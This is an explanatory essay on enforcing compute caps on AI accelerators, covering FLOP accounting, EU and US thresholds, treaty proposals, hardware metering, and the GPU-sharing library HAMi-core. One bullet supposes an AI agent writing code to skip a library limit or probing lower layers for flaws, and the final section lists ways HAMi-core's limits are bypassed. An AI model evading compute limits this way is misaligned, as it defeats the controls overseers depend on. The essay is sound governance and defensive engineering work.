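# Enforcing compute caps on AI hardware: why a software library cannot do it, and what the kernel, hypervisor, firmware and chip can do

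## Compute caps and the layers of a machine that runs AI

A compute cap is a limit on how much calculation an AI system may use. Companies train large AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). These chips are expensive, few firms can make them, and a large model needs thousands of them at once, so computation is one of the few inputs to AI that an outsider could hope to count. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, points out that chips, unlike software, cannot be copied and sent across a border at almost no cost.

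Much of the debate about compute caps concerns how high the limit should be and who should agree to it, but a cap also needs a way to enforce it. Some part of the computer has to count or ration operations and stop the work when the allowance runs out. A machine that runs AI has layers, from the user's program down through the operating system to the chip's circuits, and different people control different layers. A cap does little if it sits in a layer where the people it is meant to limit can delete it.

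### FLOP and FLOP/s

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in floating-point form, a kind of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines the term more broadly, as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so on a literal reading storing such a number also counts.

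FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while the speed of a chip or a cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The usual unit of comparison is the H100, an accelerator that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives its speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips are sometimes idle until data reaches them.

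People often confuse the two units, partly because "FLOPs" can mean a number of operations and "FLOPS" the number per second. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024), for example, describes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations as operations per second. A threshold at that speed would exempt anyone with fewer than ten billion H100s.

Capping speed and capping total compute also require different mechanisms. A chip's design sets its top speed, and its maker can lower that speed permanently. Capping the total is harder because some component must keep a running count through restarts, over months and, for a large training run, across thousands of chips.

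### Thresholds that trigger duties

The compute figures now in law are thresholds that bring obligations when crossed but allow the computation to continue. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The model is then classed as having systemic risk, which carries stricter duties. A provider may contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

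In the United States, California's SB 53 sets the state compute threshold in force. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, the date Morrison Foerster (2025) gave when the governor signed it.

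Illinois follows on January 1, 2027, though its audit duties for large developers start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Only a handful of models now exceed that threshold, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

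A developer who passes 10^26 operations in California must therefore file documents with the state but can keep training. The developer counts the operations, and no part of the machine has to stop at that number.

### Proposals for actual caps

A real ceiling has been proposed but never put into force. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early proposal, contains a draft moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Later proposals are more detailed, and their numbers differ surprisingly widely.

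The strictest proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. For further training of an existing model, the prohibition starts at 10^23. Developers have already exceeded these limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

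Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any AI output, counting both training and operation. He would also limit a running system to 10^20 FLOP/s and require reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. When he wrote, no existing model had used as much as 10^27 FLOP in training. He treats both caps as starting values that governments can adjust.

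The gap between the two limits changes the engineering problem. Aguirre's speed limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed, so his caps concern a small number of very large data centres. The MIRI figure applies to much smaller installations. Sixty-four H100s at full speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, and 64 chips fit in a few cabinets.

For this reason the MIRI draft also bars anyone from keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues argue that an illegally large run on unmonitored chips would then be infeasibly slow. The arithmetic supports this for training from scratch, since 16 H100s at full speed need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The argument is weaker for the scheme's other thresholds, because the same 16 chips would pass the 10^23 limit on further training in about ten weeks, or five months at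 half speed, and would pass the monitoring threshold in a week.

The third proposal focuses on the mechanism and sets no ceiling of its own. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for "tamper-proof FLOP caps". Each accelerator would track its own computation and halt automatically at a set amount. The meter could be built into new chips or added to existing ones as a secure module, perhaps one that disables itself when it detects tampering. Making the caps tamper-proof is still a goal, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect several more years of research. They also concede that a developer might still split a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap. As a quicker but weaker alternative, they suggest offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds an unused, signed allowance.

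A fixed compute cap also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He doubts that a compute limit would stay useful for long if the most capable AI systems followed the same trend. At that rate, a cap would have to shrink about a hundredfold in five years to keep capability constant. The mechanism's designers would therefore want a way to change the cap after the hardware has left the factory, and the power to change it would itself need protection.

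### One matrix multiplication, from Python to the chip

Suppose a researcher writes a line of Python that multiplies two matrices, each a 4,096-by-4,096 table of numbers. Every entry of the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the line requires about 137 billion FLOP. An H100 at full speed finishes in roughly 0.14 milliseconds. Reaching the EU's threshold would take about 70 trillion such matrix multiplications.

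Python itself does none of this arithmetic. It calls a software library, often PyTorch, which checks that the two tables have matching sizes and sit in the accelerator's memory. PyTorch then calls a second library from the chip maker. That one holds many ready-made GPU programs for multiplying matrices and picks one that suits the size and the number format. (Programmers call these small GPU programs "kernels", an unlucky name, since they have nothing to do with the kernel of the operating system.)

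The next layer is the driver, the code through which programs reach the accelerator. Part of it is another library inside the researcher's program. This library writes a command into a queue in memory, specifying which GPU program to run and where the data is, then writes to a special address, the "doorbell", to signal to the accelerator that work is waiting. The other part belongs to the operating system's kernel, the core that controls processes, memory and devices. When the researcher's program starts, the kernel opens the device, reserves memory and gives the program its queue and doorbell. After that, on current NVIDIA accelerators, the kernel normally takes no part in individual commands, because going through it for each one would slow everything down.

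The accelerator stores its own code, called firmware, and runs it on a small management processor. The firmware has already set the clock speeds and power limits and prepared the queues. Dedicated circuits now fetch the command, split the multiplication into tiles and distribute them among the chip's processing cores. Arithmetic units in those cores multiply and add, and the result is stored in the accelerator's memory.

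Two further layers lie beneath the operating system, and the Python program never interacts with either directly. In a cloud data centre, the researcher's operating system usually runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and a hypervisor below it controls which real hardware the virtual machine may use. If the hypervisor assigns it a whole accelerator, commands still travel straight from the program to the chip, but the hypervisor set up that connection and can cut it. The other layer is the main board's firmware, called BIOS or UEFI. At power-on, it prepares the processor and memory, finds the accelerators, gives them addresses and starts the operating system or hypervisor. After that, it is mostly inactive.

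The kernel, hypervisor and BIOS have authority over the machine, but the arithmetic doesn't pass through them. They can grant or withdraw access to an accelerator, and at best they receive summary figures that the accelerator reports about itself. The software library can record every multiplication in detail but has no authority over the machine. Only the accelerator's own firmware and circuits are close enough to the arithmetic to measure it directly and are also able to stop it.

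### Which limits bind whom

Processors enforce levels of privilege among the programs they run. An ordinary program runs in a restricted mode, in which the processor blocks it from accessing devices or other programs' memory without permission. The kernel grants that permission and so has more privilege, and a hypervisor has more privilege than the kernels it hosts. At every layer, therefore, a control can restrict only code that has less privilege than the control and cannot replace it.

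Both conditions are needed. A limit inside PyTorch fails the first, because a library runs with the same privilege as the program that loads it, and the program can run without it. A limit in the BIOS may pass the first, because the BIOS starts before the operating system, but fail the second, because on many machines the owner can install a different version.

| Layer | Part in the multiplication | Who normally controls it |
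|---|---|---|
| Software library | Chooses the GPU program and sends it off | Program author |
| Kernel and driver | Gives the program its memory and queue on the accelerator | Machine administrator; inside a rented virtual machine, the tenant |
| Hypervisor | Decides which accelerators a virtual machine can use | Cloud operator |
| Main-board firmware (BIOS/UEFI) | Prepares processor, memory and accelerators at power-on | Machine administrator or cloud operator, using the board maker's code |
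| Accelerator firmware | Sets clocks and power limits, prepares queues | Chip maker writes and signs it; administrator installs it |
| Silicon | Fetches commands and does the arithmetic | Chip maker, at manufacture |

A company that trains models in its own data centre is the program author, administrator and operator, which leaves only two parties in the table, the company and the chip maker.

Cryptography can keep an owner from replacing the lower layers. Secure boot checks that firmware carries an approved cryptographic signature before letting it run. The root of trust is the small piece of hardware or fixed code on which all later checks depend. Remote attestation lets a distant party check a device's signed statement about its identity and the code it runs. Aguirre points out that most modern phones already accept only approved operating-system software.

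He also believes that the relevant AI chips already contain the hardware for a first version of his scheme, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues expect years of research before a tamper-proof cap. The two views are closer than they look. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that licensing through firmware could arrive within a year, with low resistance to tampering. Whether low resistance is good enough depends on whom the cap has to bind, and the candidates differ a great deal:

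- A careless user starts a job that runs longer or larger than intended. A limit in a software library will do, because the user is not trying to get round it.
- A tenant rents a virtual machine and usually has full administrator rights inside it. A kernel limit inside that virtual machine is the tenant's to remove. The hypervisor's limits hold, as long as the hypervisor has no exploitable flaw.
- An AI agent that can run code has the privilege of whatever account it works under. On paper that makes it an ordinary program. But it can write new code that skips a library, and a capable one can look for flaws in the layers beneath, so a kernel limit is the minimum and a hypervisor gives some margin.
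- The machine's owner controls everything from the library to the BIOS and can open the case. That leaves accelerator firmware that the owner cannot replace, or the silicon itself.
- A state can do all that an owner can. It also has laboratories for taking chips apart, and it may have legal power over the cloud operator or chip maker on whom the limit depends.

The MIRI draft agreement has to bind states, and it does not rely on the chip alone to do so. Scher and colleagues want the chips to eventually have tamper-resistant mechanisms, but their agreement would begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the hardware.

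## Stating a FLOP cap so that a machine can check it

Suppose a government forbids anyone to use more than 10^25 FLOP to train an AI model, and an engineer has to build the component that stops training at that limit. The rule leaves open which operations count, on which chips and over what period. Defensible answers to these questions can produce FLOP counts that differ by a factor of two, ten or even several hundred.

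Thresholds can tolerate this vagueness better than a cap because they only require developers to give an estimate. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, calls for clear standards in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the question of which activities to count is unresolved. The European Commission (2025) gives fairly detailed answers in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, but it wrote them for developers who estimate their own totals, and several would be hard to build into a meter.

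### One training run on 10,000 chips

The H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s applies to BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, and to dense arithmetic, in which the chip skips no zeros, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting. Engineers call the share of this top speed that a training run actually reaches its utilisation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models. At 40 percent, the time needed for 10^25 FLOP is

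10^25 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 293,000 chip-days,

or about 29 days on 10,000 chips.

Each chip performs 10^21 FLOP in that month, one ten-thousandth of the cap. A meter that stopped each chip at 10^25 would never trigger, because a single H100 would need centuries to get there. Stopping each chip at 10^21 doesn't work either, because a developer with 20,000 chips could reach 2 × 10^25 before any meter triggered, and a university group with one H100 would lose the use of it after a month of unrelated work. Somebody has to add up the FLOP from all the chips that worked on the same model, which is a separate problem.

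A speed limit doesn't require a running total, but it does require an averaging period. The chips in this example average 396 trillion FLOP/s over the month and may run much faster in bursts, so a limit of 500 trillion FLOP/s would permit the run if the meter averaged over a day but might stop it if the meter averaged over a millisecond. A speed limit caps the total only when combined with a time limit, because running at half the speed for twice as long performs the same number of operations.

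A total needs a starting point. The job is the easiest unit for a machine to count, because the software that schedules work on a cluster records when each job begins and ends. But developers often stop and resume training, and a per-job count would go back to zero with each new job. A per-model count has to follow the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, through every job that changed them. The European Commission tells developers who merge models, or start from an existing one, to include the earlier training in their count.

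Experts disagree about how to count the training compute of a model made by combining others. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer combines into one larger model. Adding them up gives 10^26 FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25, because they think combining models mostly pools existing abilities. They concede that a developer could hide computation this way. A chip's meter can't determine the correct total, because that depends on where the parameters came from before anyone loaded them onto the chip.

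### Which operations count

Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Chip makers count this as two operations when they state a chip's speed, but some profilers (performance-measuring tools) count it as one, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Such a profiler would report the matrix multiplication described earlier as 69 billion FLOP instead of 137 billion. Epoch AI counts two in its database of models. A cap that doesn't specify the convention is ambiguous by a factor of two.

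The number format also affects how long a run takes. Many chips can also calculate in FP8, an 8-bit format, and Erben and colleagues note that halving the length of the numbers typically doubles the speed. If the run above used FP8 at the same utilisation, each chip would still perform 10^21 operations, but the run would finish in about 15 days instead of 29.

The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This is defensible, since Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The rule suits a meter that counts operations, but if the meter measures time or energy, using 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) changes the result a great deal.

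There are also integer formats, but the EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations. Read literally, it would count an integer calculation as zero operations. California's law counts both, and an enforceable cap would have to do the same.

Chips can also skip some operations. Some NVIDIA chips run models faster when half the parameters, in a fixed pattern, are zero. Many large models also have a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each piece of text. In both cases, Erben and colleagues would count only the operations that involve active, non-zero parameters. This seems right for a cap on work done, but rated speeds for sparse arithmetic usually include the skipped multiplications, so an estimate based on them can be twice the true figure.

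In other cases the chip does more arithmetic than the model's mathematics requires. Training alternates between a forward pass, which runs data through the model to produce an output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but developers often discard some of these to save memory and recalculate them later. The European Commission leaves this recomputation out of the total, but an operation counter on the chip would include it. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation in a training step, so a developer who recomputes everything executes about a third more operations than the Commission counts.

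### Training and inference

Inference means running a trained model. A cap on training should exclude it, but modern training includes a lot of inference. For example, developers have models generate training data and then train on the best of it. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the computation for all 100, unless the samples are publicly accessible, in which case the developer need not count any of it. The Commission also exempts safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that grade the main model's answers.

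None of these distinctions is visible in the arithmetic. A chip performs the same kind of forward pass whether the model is generating training data or answering a customer, and the Commission's rules may count or exclude that computation depending on whether the developer publishes the output.

Excluding all inference from the count would leave a very large gap. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11. A meter that counted only the training would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. They would count both, because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. They recommend not counting the compute used to generate synthetic data that any model could learn from, but acknowledge that the AI Act lists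 synthetic data among the things to include.

More inference compute also makes finished models more capable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its counterpart o1, which had extra training in reasoning and spent longer on each answer. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent with a small amount of additional computation. A training cap would not limit the part of that gain that came from spending longer on each answer.

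The simplest rule to enforce would be to count everything the chips do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting all of a project's computation, though for reporting purposes. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques, because a developer would then need separate hardware for the work that counts and the work that doesn't. A cap that counts everything would also cover ordinary service to customers, so it would have to be higher than a cap on training alone, or the operator would have to serve customers from other chips.

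### Ways of counting, and how far off they are

The cheapest method needs no measurement. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The backward pass takes about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts, but that work is usually minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

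The formula needs adjusting for unusual designs. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. For BitNet, which stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions, Erben and colleagues suggest that the multiplier of six could fall as low as 0.16. They divide six by an estimated 38-fold energy saving, so the result isn't really a count of operations. The formula's bigger weakness for enforcement is that both inputs come from the developer. It can be used to check whether a declaration is consistent, but not to detect an undeclared run.

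The main alternative multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, running time and utilisation, as in the calculation above for the 10,000 chips. Across 23 models for which both estimates were possible, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide spread. Erben and colleagues propose taking the harmonic mean of the two, an average that leans towards the lower figure. That may be fine for a reporting duty, but under a cap it would favour anyone who had understated an input, so the higher figure would be safer.

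AI frameworks can count FLOP as a program runs. PyTorch's FlopCounterMode intercepts each operation and calculates its FLOP from the sizes of the matrices. It counts the FLOP that the mathematics requires, regardless of how the chip carries it out, and researchers use it as the reference for testing other methods. However, it has to run inside the developer's program and counts only operations that go through the framework.

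Accelerators also have performance counters, circuits that record events such as arithmetic operations and memory accesses so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. These counts come closest to the work the chip did, including recomputation, but they are less useful for attributing that work to individual programs. Erben and colleagues note that when several programs share a GPU, the operator cannot measure each one's utilisation separately.

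A clock-cycle counter is simpler still, but it measures time, which someone has to convert into operations. Suppose a regulator gives each of the 10,000 chips enough cycles for 29 days, assuming BF16 at 40 percent utilisation. A developer who switches to FP8 at the same utilisation performs 2 × 10^21 operations per chip before the allowance runs out, and the cluster reaches twice the cap. If the regulator instead assumes the worst case, FP8 at full speed, the allowance shrinks to less than six days, and the original BF16 run stops at a fifth of the cap. When a job mixes formats, Erben and colleagues recommend the cautious assumption about format and accept that it will overstate the total.

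Energy has a similar conversion problem, but one project has measured the error. *FLOP Around and Find Out*, supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, ran 88 small workloads that imitated language-model training on two V100s, an older NVIDIA accelerator. The author fitted each estimator to two thirds of the workloads and tested it on the rest, using FlopCounterMode as the reference, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1 percent for an estimator that combined power, memory activity and traffic between the chips, 12.9 percent for one that used power alone, and 10.4 percent for a small neural network.

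These numbers are encouraging for a method that needs no access to the developer's code. But half the errors were larger than the median, and with the first estimator many workloads were off by more than 20 percent. Every workload used 16-bit arithmetic, so the test does not show how large the error would be for a job that switches to FP8. The error also grew in tests that simulated an operator trying to get a low reading.

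| Method | What it needs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | The developer's figures for model and data | About 6% low for one large model; misses undeclared work |
| Chips × speed × time × utilisation | Cluster records and an honest utilisation figure | Differs from the formula above by about 1.4 times |
| Framework counter | A place inside the developer's program | Misses operations outside the framework |
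| Hardware performance counters | Access to the chip's own readings | Include recomputation; hard to split between programs |
| Clock cycles | A counter on the chip and an assumed speed | Off by a factor of two or more if format or utilisation changes |
| Energy | Power readings and calibration on known workloads | Median 10 to 15% on two old chips, all in 16-bit arithmetic |

### Measuring on the chip

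Users can reset existing performance counters, which matters more for a cap than how accurate the counters are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses what would have to replace them. The report came out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, and it mainly surveys possible designs and open questions.

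In the "compute accounting" scheme, meters on the accelerator record clock cycles or other signs of activity. Ideally, a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine can't read or alter, collects the readings. A security module then signs them with a private key unique to that chip. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which it received before the measurements began.

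The signature shows which chip the figure came from and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the meter was right. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about secure modules in general, whose output can't be trusted if the input is corrupt, even when the processing is correct. They therefore want "secure meters", which would count much the same things as performance counters but could be reset only by an authorised event, such as a licence renewal, and not by users.

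O'Gara and colleagues list seven quantities that such meters could track, including uses of the floating-point and integer units, data moved to and from memory or between chips, energy, and clock cycles. One licensing design they cite meters clock cycles because these are easy to track and relatively hard to tamper with. Metering several quantities at once would make a false reading easier to notice. In the FP8 example, a count of arithmetic operations would reveal the job that a cycle count understates. O'Gara and colleagues list which quantities to meter, and how to do so securely, as questions for further research.

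The total also has to survive a loss of power. O'Gara and colleagues propose a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the chip is off. Flash memory can hold the value, but it is slow and wears out if rewritten too often. They therefore suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, and adding a capacitor that stores enough charge for a last save when the power fails. An H100 at top speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so losing one hour's count would leave less than half a percent of a 10^21 FLOP allowance uncounted. Repeated losses would add up, however, and O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to expect deliberately timed power cuts.

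A 64-bit counter that recorded every operation would overflow after about five hours at an H100's top speed. Counting in units of a trillion operations would avoid this with no meaningful loss of precision.

### What a usable specification must state

The point at which the machine must stop a run depends on the permitted error. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it to be accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, a reading of 10^25 FLOP could mean that the run has used 1.3 × 10^25. To guarantee that no run exceeds a cap of 10^25, the machine would have to stop at a reading of about 7.7 × 10^24. Some runs would then end after using only 5.4 × 10^24, little more than half their legal allowance. In a reporting scheme, an error of this size leads only to an unnecessary form or a missing one.

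A version of the 10^25 rule that an engineer could implement might therefore read as follows. The values are examples, and a regulator could choose others.

- The unit is one operation that the chip executes, floating-point or integer, in any number format. A multiplication with its addition counts as two. Recomputation counts and skipped zeros don't.
- The counter is a secure meter of arithmetic operations on each accelerator, which records them in trillions. A second meter, for clock cycles, serves as a check.
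- The period runs from the day an authority registers the cluster until the same authority closes the account. Restarts and new jobs do not reset the count.
- The scope is everything that the registered chips do, including inference, plus the recorded total of any existing model that the developer loads. When a chip fails, its count stays in the sum.
- The permitted error is 10 percent in either direction, which a testing laboratory confirms on reference workloads in every number format that the chip supports. The machine stops at a reading of 9 × 10^24.
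- At the limit, the chips finish saving the model and then refuse further work until they receive a signed authorisation. They do the same if a meter fails or its two readings disagree.

O'Gara and colleagues mention that a chip that reaches its limit could be slowed down, or have a single function such as memory transfers restricted, instead of being switched off entirely. On a large cluster, this may have nearly the same effect as a shutdown, because the chips in a training run usually wait for one another at every step, so one slow chip can hold up all the others.

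## What a software library can limit, and why the limit does not bind

A software library is the easiest place to put a limit, because it needs no new hardware and no help from the chip maker. Commercial data centres already use such libraries to ration accelerators. One is HAMi-core, part of the open-source project HAMi (Heterogeneous AI Computing Virtualization Middleware). Its developers built it to share GPUs rather than to govern AI, but a compute cap in a library would have to work in much the same way.

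HAMi lets several containers share one GPU, because accelerators often sit idle. A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs separately from other containers, but shares the machine's kernel with them. A typical service that answers requests with a trained model uses only 20 to 40 percent of a GPU's computing capacity, according to HAMi's *GPU Virtualization Principles*. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software for data centres, accepted HAMi in August 2024, according to CNCF's *HAMi* page, and has since promoted it to "incubating", the middle of its three maturity levels, as CNCF (2026) announced in July.

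### How HAMi-core intercepts a program's calls

HAMi works with Kubernetes, software that starts and manages containers across a cluster. A user can request part of a GPU, such as 4,000 mebibytes (MiB) of its memory and 30 percent of its computing capacity. Kubernetes then starts the user's container on a machine with enough of both available.

Before the user's program runs, HAMi adds the HAMi-core library to the container, along with a one-line file that contains the library's location. Linux reads this file each time a program starts and loads HAMi-core before the program's other libraries. HAMi also passes the two limits to the container as environment variables, which are named settings that programs inherit when they start.

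HAMi-core then replaces the function that programs use to look up other functions by name. When PyTorch looks up the NVIDIA function that submits work to the GPU, it gets HAMi-core's version instead, which applies the limit and then calls NVIDIA's. Neither the program nor the driver has to be changed.

Limiting memory this way is fairly simple. Each time the program requests GPU memory, HAMi-core adds the request to what the container already uses. If the sum exceeds the limit, HAMi-core returns the same "out of memory" error that a full GPU would produce. It also reports the limit as the GPU's total memory, so a container with a 4,000 MiB limit appears to have a 4,000 MiB GPU.

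Computation is harder to limit because a request to run a GPU program doesn't include the number of FLOP the program will take. HAMi-core therefore limits computation indirectly, using a method called a token bucket.

### A token bucket, with numbers

A token bucket is a counter that refills over time. Every piece of work costs tokens, and work that costs more than the bucket contains has to wait. VG and PS (2025), in *GPU-Virt-Bench*, a set of tests for GPU-sharing software, give the refill rule as

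tokens available = min(bucket size, tokens left + refill rate × time elapsed).

The bucket size limits how much work a program can save up for a burst, and the refill rate sets its long-run share.

A GPU program divides its work into blocks, which the chip distributes among its cores. HAMi-core deducts one token from a container's bucket for each block. Suppose a GPU can process ten blocks per millisecond and a container is allowed 30 percent of it, so its bucket refills at three tokens per millisecond. The bucket holds at most 300 tokens and starts full. The container has a queue of GPU programs to run one after another, each with 200 blocks, so each program uses 200 tokens and occupies the GPU for 20 milliseconds.

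| Time (ms) | Tokens before | What happens | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | First GPU program starts | 100 |
| 20 | 160 | First one finishes; the next has to wait | 160 |
| 33 | 200 | Second GPU program starts | 0 |
| 100 | 200 | Third GPU program starts | 0 |
| 167 | 200 | Fourth GPU program starts | 0 |

After the initial burst, the container starts one GPU program every 67 milliseconds and keeps the GPU busy for 20 of those milliseconds, or 30 percent of the time.

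The example works only because every block takes the same time. If the blocks contained twice as much arithmetic, each GPU program would run for 40 milliseconds but still use the same number of tokens, and the container would get 60 percent of the GPU. HAMi-core therefore adjusts the refill rate. A background thread reads the GPU's utilisation, by default every 100 milliseconds according to VG and PS. When utilisation is above the container's share, HAMi-core adds fewer tokens. In the example, it would have to halve the refill rate to bring the container back to 30 percent.

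*Breaking the Tradeoff*, by Liu, Qiao and colleagues, defines utilisation as the percentage of time in which the GPU's cores are active, however much arithmetic they do. A program that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could therefore perform about twice as many FLOP at the same 30 percent utilisation. The utilisation figure used earlier to estimate training compute is a different measure.

HAMi-core also doesn't limit the total compute a container uses. A container with a 30 percent share can keep running for years. In principle, adding a compute cap would take only a small change. The library would deduct FLOP instead of blocks from the bucket and fill the bucket only once, so the program would stop for good when the bucket was empty. But a cap on the total would also need a lasting record of what each container had used, which HAMi-core doesn't need for limiting shares.

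### How accurately HAMi-core holds a share

In *Lab 3* of HAMi's documentation, a contributor named saiyam1814 tested both limits on a Tesla T4, a small NVIDIA accelerator with 15,360 MiB of memory. In the memory test, a container with a 4,000 MiB limit requested memory 512 MiB at a time. The first seven requests succeeded, and HAMi-core refused the eighth. Two other containers on the same GPU kept running.

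The compute limit was much less steady. A container with a 30 percent share multiplied matrices in an endless loop while the tester read the GPU's utilisation every five seconds. The twelve readings ranged from 0 to 84 percent and averaged exactly 30 percent. A separate three-minute average was 27.6 percent. A token bucket should behave this way, with bursts of work followed by enforced pauses.

The tester had to select a strict setting to get this result. By default, HAMi-core lets a container exceed its share when the rest of the GPU is idle, and saiyam1814 notes that the same job would have run at 100 percent under that default. The default makes sense for a company that wants to use its hardware fully, but it would be useless for a cap, because a developer with its own GPU has no other users to leave capacity for.

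VG and PS tested HAMi-core on an A100, a larger data-centre accelerator, and compared it with BUD-FCSP, a similar product, and with the same GPU running neither. Their accuracy and interference figures come from tests with four tenants sharing the GPU.

| Measure | No sharing software | HAMi-core | BUD-FCSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to submit a GPU program (microseconds) | 4.2 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
| Loss of throughput | 0% | 18.5% | 9.2% |
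| Accuracy in holding the compute share | – | 85.4% | 92.7% |
| Slowdown from a demanding neighbour | – | 24.3% | 12.1% |

An accuracy of 85.4 percent means a container's utilisation missed its target by 14.6 percent of that target. With a target of 25 percent, the container would have got about 21 or 29 percent. The formula that VG and PS use gives both the same score. The result therefore doesn't show whether HAMi-core tends to allow too much or too little, which would matter a great deal for a compute cap.

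HAMi-core adds 11 microseconds to each submission, and Liu and colleagues note that GPU programs often finish in under 100 microseconds. When a program submits thousands of short pieces of work, HAMi-core's checks could take up a noticeable share of the time.

VG and PS work for Bud Ecosystem, the company that developed BUD-FCSP, so they have an interest in the result. They also give each product an overall score relative to Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's way of partitioning a chip in hardware, but they simulated MIG from specifications and published results instead of running it. The overall scores, 72 percent for HAMi-core and 85 percent for BUD-FCSP, are therefore less reliable than the figures in the table, which don't depend on the simulation. All the tests used one model of GPU, and those that resembled language models used small artificial workloads.

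These tests measured how precisely HAMi-core limits programs that call it, but a compute cap also has to limit programs that don't. If the figures are roughly right, an error of 15 percent wouldn't by itself rule out using a library as a cap. The European Commission accepts estimates with twice that error, and a regulator could set the limit lower to leave a margin.

### When HAMi's own documentation says the limit does not apply

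HAMi's *Troubleshooting* page lists four reasons why a container might exceed its memory limit:

- A switch in the container's environment has turned HAMi-core off.
- The program runs in a container inside another container, and the inner one doesn't inherit the file that loads HAMi-core.
- The program reaches the driver directly instead of going through HAMi-core.
- The administrator hasn't made NVIDIA's software for running containers the default on that machine.

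The switch also turns off the compute limit, and HAMi describes it as only for debugging. A separate setting relaxes or removes the compute limit alone.

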